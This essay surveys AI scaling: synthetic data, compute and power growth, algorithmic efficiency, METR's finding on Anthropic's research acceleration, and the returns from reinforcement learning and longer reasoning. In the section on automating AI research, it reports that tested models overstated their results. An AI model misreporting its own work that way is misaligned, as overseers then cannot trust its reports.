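The models collapsed when synthetic text replaced the original text. A second study covered by Silicon Canals found no collapse when researchers kept the human text and added each generation's output to it. Rare facts then stay in the training set, although their share shrinks as synthetic text is added. Machine-written text on the web is therefore less of a threat to developers who keep their older collections and filter what they add.

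To teach a model something new with generated data, rather than just avoid collapse, developers need some way to tell good output from bad. If a model answers 30% of a set of hard problems correctly and its successor trains on all the answers, most of those training examples will be wrong. But if a program can run the code or check the proof, developers can discard the failures and train on answers that are nearly all correct. The checker adds information the model did not have about which of its attempts succeeded.

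In 2024 Epoch AI judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. More recently, it reported that AI development relies heavily on synthetic data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In subjects without automatic checkers, people may have to judge the examples, and their time is limited. According to a 2025 Google Research paper cited by Silicon Canals, having people concentrate on labelling harder examples could improve results. Synthetic data therefore relieves shortages of mathematics and code much more than shortages of, say, local knowledge or writing in minority languages.

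### Chips, money and electricity

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year and training cost grows 3.5-fold. Better chips explain most of the difference, since a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can keep outgrowing chip sales only if training runs use a larger share of the world's chips or last longer, and neither can go on indefinitely.

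There is still a lot of room for larger training runs. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, all the chips together would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in three months, a hundred times as many as Grok 4 needed. A run of that size would use the entire stock of public text.

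The leading companies have been growing by taking a larger share of these chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the total by the end of that year. If they started at 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than chip production. Anthropic's spending has shown no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

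Faster chip production would be very expensive. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have absorbed the spare capacity, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year. If it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise it expects compute growth at the leading companies to slow within the next few years. Even then it expects compute to keep growing, because constant spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

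Electricity seems less likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40% a year. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, in about two years. Epoch AI expects these trends to last through 2030. However, single sites may grow too slowly for the largest training runs. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site before then, the record for computing power at one site will grow a little over twofold a year, so developers who want their runs to grow fivefold a year will have to spread them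 over several sites or train for longer.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double about every seven. The derivation assumes that investment in compute also drives progress in methods, and it relies on compute and the time horizon both having grown steadily from 2019 to 2025. Horizons have since grown faster, and METR does not attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to compute, so the proportion may have changed.

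### Does a bigger budget keep its lead?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually let developers with small budgets almost catch up with those whose budgets keep growing. It compares a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending about 3.6-fold each year. For both, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and better training methods multiply effective compute by a further 2.8. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the second's about fourteenfold.

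Both developers' reducible losses fall as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.155. At first the richer developer's falls much faster and the gap widens. Later there is so little reducible loss left that the gap must close. The paper's constants give these results:

| Year | Richer developer's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
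| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years. The last row is impossible in practice, since $114 trillion is about a year of world output, but a richer developer that stopped increasing its budget earlier would lose its lead sooner. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's 2020 paper, the gap peaks after about ten years.

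The argument is sound for loss, but loss may be the wrong thing to compare. The ratio between the two losses keeps growing even as the gap shrinks, as the last column shows. Nobody has established that a model's errors per step fall in proportion to its reducible loss, but if they did, the richer developer's model could complete tasks about twice as long as its rival's in year 3 and seven times as long in year 10.

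*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, generalizes this. The lead eventually vanishes on any measure with a ceiling, such as an exam score, but lasts on measures without one, unless they grow extremely slowly with compute. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so a better model adds little once cheap models are nearly always right. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so a stronger model always helps. In chess, too, the strongest engines may keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, and most players need nothing stronger.

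The prediction also depends on shared progress in methods, and in 2026 some of that progress stayed secret. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed details of what was driving its acceleration from METR's published report, partly to avoid helping others go faster. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow convergence considerably, but they argue that convergence would still happen in the long run on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress keeps spreading.

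Evidence on the actual gap is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best models overall, but they measured this with MMLU-Pro, an exam on which scores cannot exceed 100%. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Open-weight models are only a rough stand-in for "meek" ones, since some of their developers have large budgets and can learn from the leaders' outputs.

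A lag of six or seven months is short, but it is not convergence. The leading models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a rival that stayed that far behind on that index would always trail by seven or eight points. Buyers who need the strongest available model would keep paying for the lead, while those with a fixed task could wait half a year and use a cheaper model.

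## How much progress comes from better methods instead of more compute?

A developer can improve a model by using more compute, or by finding a training method that gets more out of each operation. Suppose the best method of 2024 needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a method from 2025 reaches the same score with a quarter of that. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 gets a model as good as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Researchers call this larger number effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year.

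If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the reducible loss takes between two and three years. Better methods cut that to about a year and a half if they add the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

The critics' first premise, that each additional unit of compute improves models less, assumes a fixed method, but successive models usually differ in both compute and method. If most of the improvement since 2020 came from better methods, it is weaker evidence for scaling than it looks. But a slowdown in compute growth would then also slow progress less, as long as researchers kept finding better methods.

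### Estimating the gain from benchmark scores

To separate the two effects, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first looked at models that differ in size but share a training method. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k sets how much capability rises when compute is multiplied, and b measures the quality of the method.

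Within a family of models trained in the same way, b is constant, so comparing its members gives k. Three families from Meta had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then used this k to calculate b for other models from their capability and compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise capability that much with compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The compute needed to reach a given capability was therefore falling about sixfold a year. Under the same formula, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year, so methods and compute contributed almost equally.

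The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it changes a lot with small changes in k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain per year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. Allowing for error within each family, the range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. The LLaMA 3.1 models improved unusually little with compute, so the formula gives a higher estimate of the progress from methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the small improvement and trust that family's estimate less.

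The formula also counts only training compute. When a reasoning model scores higher because it uses more compute per answer, the formula counts the gain as a better method. And it uses the same k at every scale, although a new method might save more compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP than in one of 10²¹. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this.

Better methods may also explain an earlier acceleration. In the same data, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. On its own, the detected change is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because the detection method also found accelerations in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none. But growth in METR's time horizons, a separate measure, also sped up in 2024.

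### Better data or better models?

Training text is part of the method too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contribution of the text from that of everything else in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and some used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

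Patel and Han trained models using combinations of training recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models by their average scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, because losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text. They ran multiple random seeds to reduce noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, so newer data helped even with an older recipe. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

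That is far below sixfold a year. One reason is that Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues also includes reinforcement learning, reasoning and methods that companies keep secret. Another may be that Patel and Han's experiments were small. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them.

Small training runs probably exaggerate the value of good data. A small network has little capacity, so removing useless text helps it a lot. A large network can learn even from mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave so little that the network would have to train on the same text dozens of times. The choice of benchmarks could add to the bias if the filters select text that resembles exam questions.

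Small runs also make better training methods look less valuable than they are. In very large runs, the adjustments to the weights can grow out of control, chips can run out of memory, and training can become too slow to finish. Much research on model design has aimed to solve these problems, which hardly arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han therefore think the main contribution of this research has been to make large amounts of compute usable. Drawing on experience of training models, Beren (2026) likewise cautions in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that making a model bigger and using more compute does not improve it as automatically as people assume.

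If better data drove most of the gains, those gains could run out, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text by only a limited amount. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might enlarge that stock.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, thinks better methods are a reason to stop relying on scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether bigger is always better and whether governments can use a model's training compute to judge its risk. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

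Hooker's main evidence is that small recent models routinely outperform much larger old ones. Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. The number before "B" in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. Two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models show the same pattern.

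Parameter counts overstate the saving in compute, because developers have trained small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

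A fivefold saving is still large, but it comes from comparing an old method with a new one. A developer deciding how much to spend today will use a current method either way, so the relevant comparison is between small and large models trained in the same way. In all three of the families that Ho and colleagues examined, capability rose with compute. Hooker's examples show that compute alone is a poor guide to how good a model is, but not that a larger run with the same method is a waste.

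Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 gave Hooker's argument stronger support. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of these advanced the frontier with under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore miss capable models. The company now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and wants regulators to also consider model abilities and the pace of research.

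Compute is still important despite these figures, and Kaplan ranks it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A figure for one model's training leaves out the experiments that led to the method, many of which fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as more compute became available and researchers used coding agents more.

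Some methods also help only in large training runs. The transformer's lead over older networks, for example, grew with scale. A researcher who tested such a method only on small models might reject it. So a company with little compute may struggle to find and recognise good methods, even if the finished model doesn't need much compute to train.

### Why did Anthropic's progress speed up?

From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined unreleased models' scores, measures of training compute and efficiency, and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3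 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, but compute could still have contributed as much each year as before. If compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and total progress doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, the contribution of methods must have tripled.

METR attributed most of the speedup in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, mainly to assist people. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, thought gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the acceleration.

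The estimate covers only tasks with clear goals, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a German summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within METR's team.

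The finding is therefore good evidence that progress can accelerate without faster growth in training compute, but much weaker evidence about which methods caused the acceleration.

### Does research have diminishing returns too?

Better methods can make up for the shrinking returns to compute only while researchers keep finding them. If good ideas become harder to find, companies will need more and more research to improve efficiency at the same rate, and people who look only at the rate of progress could miss the increase in research.

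The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's progress only doubled. This hints that research labour has diminishing returns. Taken literally, the figures would mean that progress rises with research labour to the power of about 0.28, since 12^0.28 is about 2.

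The calculation is too crude to measure anything. The productivity figures come partly from informal polls and describe a very recent model, while the doubling is an average over a year. Experiments also need chips, and making staff more productive does not increase the supply. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute to further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

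AI could offset rising research costs if it produced new ideas as well as doing routine work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

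In other experiments, too, models produced little that was original. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran autonomous research agents without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Some models were still far better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader test by a team based at Princeton. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and when their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. The sample was only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the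 submissions, which may have made them harsher.

These failures are evidence about whether today's models can find new methods on their own, not about whether such methods are running out. In Epoch AI's test, people had recently found a new method. The results also fit METR's account of Anthropic, in which AI speeds up research mostly by helping people who still choose the direction.

Even fully automated research might not keep driving its own progress indefinitely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which better AI helps to build better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if a 10% improvement in models speeds up research enough to yield another 2%, which yields another 0.4%, and so on, the total improvement levels off at 12.5%. For improvement to continue without other inputs, each round would have to produce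 at least as much as the one before, which in this example would take a loop five times as strong.

OpenAI's Pachocki expects much more from automated research. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The models' poor results at inventing methods are evidence against this for now, but newer models have already surpassed the ones tested.

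The supply of chips may also limit how much research can speed up. Help Net Security reports that by August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than the human total in June. As agents take over more of the work, tasks that are hard to automate and the compute needed for experiments could become the main constraints. In that case, slower growth in compute would also slow the search for better methods.

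## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have diminishing returns?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, yet its models kept getting better. thezvi concludes that nearly all of this progress, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. But reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought also take compute, and if their returns diminish steeply too, they have only postponed the problem that critics saw in pretraining.

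### How a checkable reward trains a model

Developers start with a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used mathematics problems, and one step of their training went roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to each of 48 problems, with its reasoning.
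2. A program gives every answer a reward. The simplest rule, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses, is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.
3. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. This number is the answer's advantage.
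4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in the others become less probable.

After thousands of such steps, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common. The reward doesn't show which line of a failed answer went wrong. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Outside mathematics, the checker can be a compiler, a set of software tests or a proof checker, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

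Unlike RL, longer reasoning changes no parameters, and its extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for RL once. But RL also teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Toby Ord tries to separate the two effects in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which describes an early reasoning model that RL improved somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning. Most of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer, which the model could use only after RL.

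### Large gains at the same loss

Kaplan's December 2026 post shows how much RL and longer reasoning can add to a pretrained model. It compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
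| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic's models had a similar history. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which share the same loss, score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The biggest step came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. As IT之家 reports, he therefore warns that a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

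So AI can improve a great deal without changes to pretraining. The comparison is less informative about how much each unit of RL compute contributes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to RL, but o3 also reasons at length before answering, and the score combines both effects. The figures do suggest that returns may be diminishing. The score rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and 6.5 points from o1 to o3, although o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1.

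### One bit per attempt

In October 2025 Ord published two arguments that RL is an inefficient way to improve a model. One, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about how much a model can learn from each token it processes. Ord measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

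In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already partly predict the next token, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt yields at most one bit in total. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token if it takes a million, as a long software task might. Ord concludes that switching to RL cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

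An attempt yields a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. When it succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at 90% success and 0.08 bits at 99%. Feedback therefore becomes scarcest when a developer wants to turn a fairly dependable model into a very dependable one.

Ord admits that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. A bit about whether a program works is also more useful than one about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 equals 2.8 bits per token, close to Ord's figure, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that a model can learn only from the reducible part, about a tenth of that. Even after this correction, pretraining offers thousands of times more information per token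 than RL on long attempts.

Yet RL has clearly worked. Ord's best guess is that it makes models much better at narrow skills but does little to broaden what they can do. DeepMind's early game-playing agents far surpassed people at the games they had trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expected fewer surprising new abilities like those that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

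*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved where the other got worse, so training in one subject did not reliably predict results in others.

### A price read from OpenAI's charts

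In his other argument, Ord assesses how much compute RL requires by comparing it with longer reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. One chart showed the score rising with RL compute and the other with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that both covered about a hundredfold range of compute. A chart from the launch of o3 covered a longer stretch of RL training and used a different version of the AIME.

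| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, longer reasoning | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o3, RL training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

In each chart the data lie roughly on a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in RL adds about half as many as a tenfold increase in reasoning length. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or about four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). Later models fitted the pattern. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On tests of software repair and graduate-level science, o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5.

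Ord then estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the equivalent of one GPT generation, would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the RL compute.

Scaling up RL was good value while RL was a small part of the training cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. If that lets the model reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, a company with hundreds of millions of users saves far more than it spends. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the point where RL cost as much as pretraining in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and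 that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained.

He thought the scaling of pretraining had stalled, and inferred that longer reasoning was the only way left to turn compute into better results. But within months, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than before. Because better pretraining also contributed to progress in 2026, that progress is a poor test of his forecast about RL.

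### Thin data and falling costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. Epoch AI agrees that more reasoning often seems cheaper than more RL for a task that a model can already solve with enough reasoning. It also agrees that when RL makes new tasks possible, it does so largely by letting the model work productively for longer, which users have to pay for.

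But Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read the slopes behind it from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and small differences in slope change the figure a lot. Taken literally, the o1 percentages give a factor of about 4,300, and the o3 percentages give about 7,400.

The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scores rose more than twice as steeply with the best method as with a widely used one. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but if a better method doubled OpenAI's slope, RL would need half as many tenfold increases in compute. In Ord's comparison, it would then need 100 times the compute instead of 10,000, the same as longer reasoning. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL in 2024, when it was a tiny part of the total cost.

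Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. From other evidence, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

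This is a good answer to the worry that users will be stuck with high bills, but only a partial answer to whether returns are diminishing. If each new ability needs longer reasoning than the last, its first users will keep paying high prices even as older abilities get cheap. Epoch AI adds that the trend may overstate how capable small models are, since they do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

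### A curve with a ceiling

Ord had to work from charts that companies had published as advertisements, but Khatri and colleagues ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was under 4% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues set 1,000 problems aside and regularly measured the share of attempts at them that succeeded. A power law fitted these results less reliably than an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

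R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach if training went on forever. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs.

With B = 1, the share of the gain is C/(C + C_mid). The model reaches half the gain at C_mid, 90% at 9 times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid, so going from 90% to 99% takes ten times as much compute as reaching 90%. In the experiments B was closer to 2, and at B = 2 the model reaches 90% at 3 times C_mid and 99% at about 10 times.

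These returns diminish differently from those of pretraining. In pretraining, increasing compute tenfold removes only about 30% of the reducible loss, but the improvement can continue for a very long time. Late in an RL run with B = 1, the same increase removes about 90% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the model soon gets close to its best performance, which may not be very good. ScaleRL, the best recipe Khatri and colleagues found, had a ceiling of 0.61, so even at that ceiling the 8-billion-parameter model would fail in about two attempts out of five.

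In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. But the extrapolation was only twofold, far shorter than Chinchilla's, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training set. RL runs also vary by chance, though the estimated ceilings of three ScaleRL runs were within about 0.02 of each other.

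The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training method. Even rounding errors can lower it. During RL, one program runs the model to write answers and another runs it to calculate the adjustments. The two give slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the training formula uses the ratio between them, so small discrepancies affect every adjustment. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs calculate the network's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so the first ceiling was not a limit of RL in general. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, removing this fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but a larger model still did better with it.

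Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by changing the formula for the adjustments, dropping problems the model had already mastered, and training on more problems at each step. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to better performance in the end, so a developer who compared only short runs would have chosen the wrong limit. Other popular changes, such as different ways of rescaling the advantages, mostly affected how fast the model reached the ceiling.

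Success on the reserved problems can also be misleading, because with small batches the model kept improving on them after it had stopped improving on other tests.

### Does the curve really level off?

Other researchers use a formula with no ceiling:

R = R₀ + b log(C/C₀)

Here b and C₀ are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, as in Ord's charts. This log-linear law cannot hold forever, because no success rate can exceed 100%, but it might hold over any range of compute that a developer can afford.

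Cheng and colleagues tested both laws, the log-linear and the sigmoid, on two RL runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over the first 200 training steps, both laws fitted almost perfectly and were nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving, as the log-linear law predicted, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened, as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics but much less dependable for coding and planning.

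The middle of a sigmoid looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale, so a run that stops there gives little information about the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not estimate the ceiling, A, with the available compute, so it analyzed only the part before the curve levels off. The floor of the pretraining curve is hard to estimate for the same reason.

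Reinforcement learning (RL) may not follow one scaling law across all tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, for agents in the game Craftax, the best score for each amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The study argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

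A ceiling would make sense if RL could only bring out what a model had learned in pretraining. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

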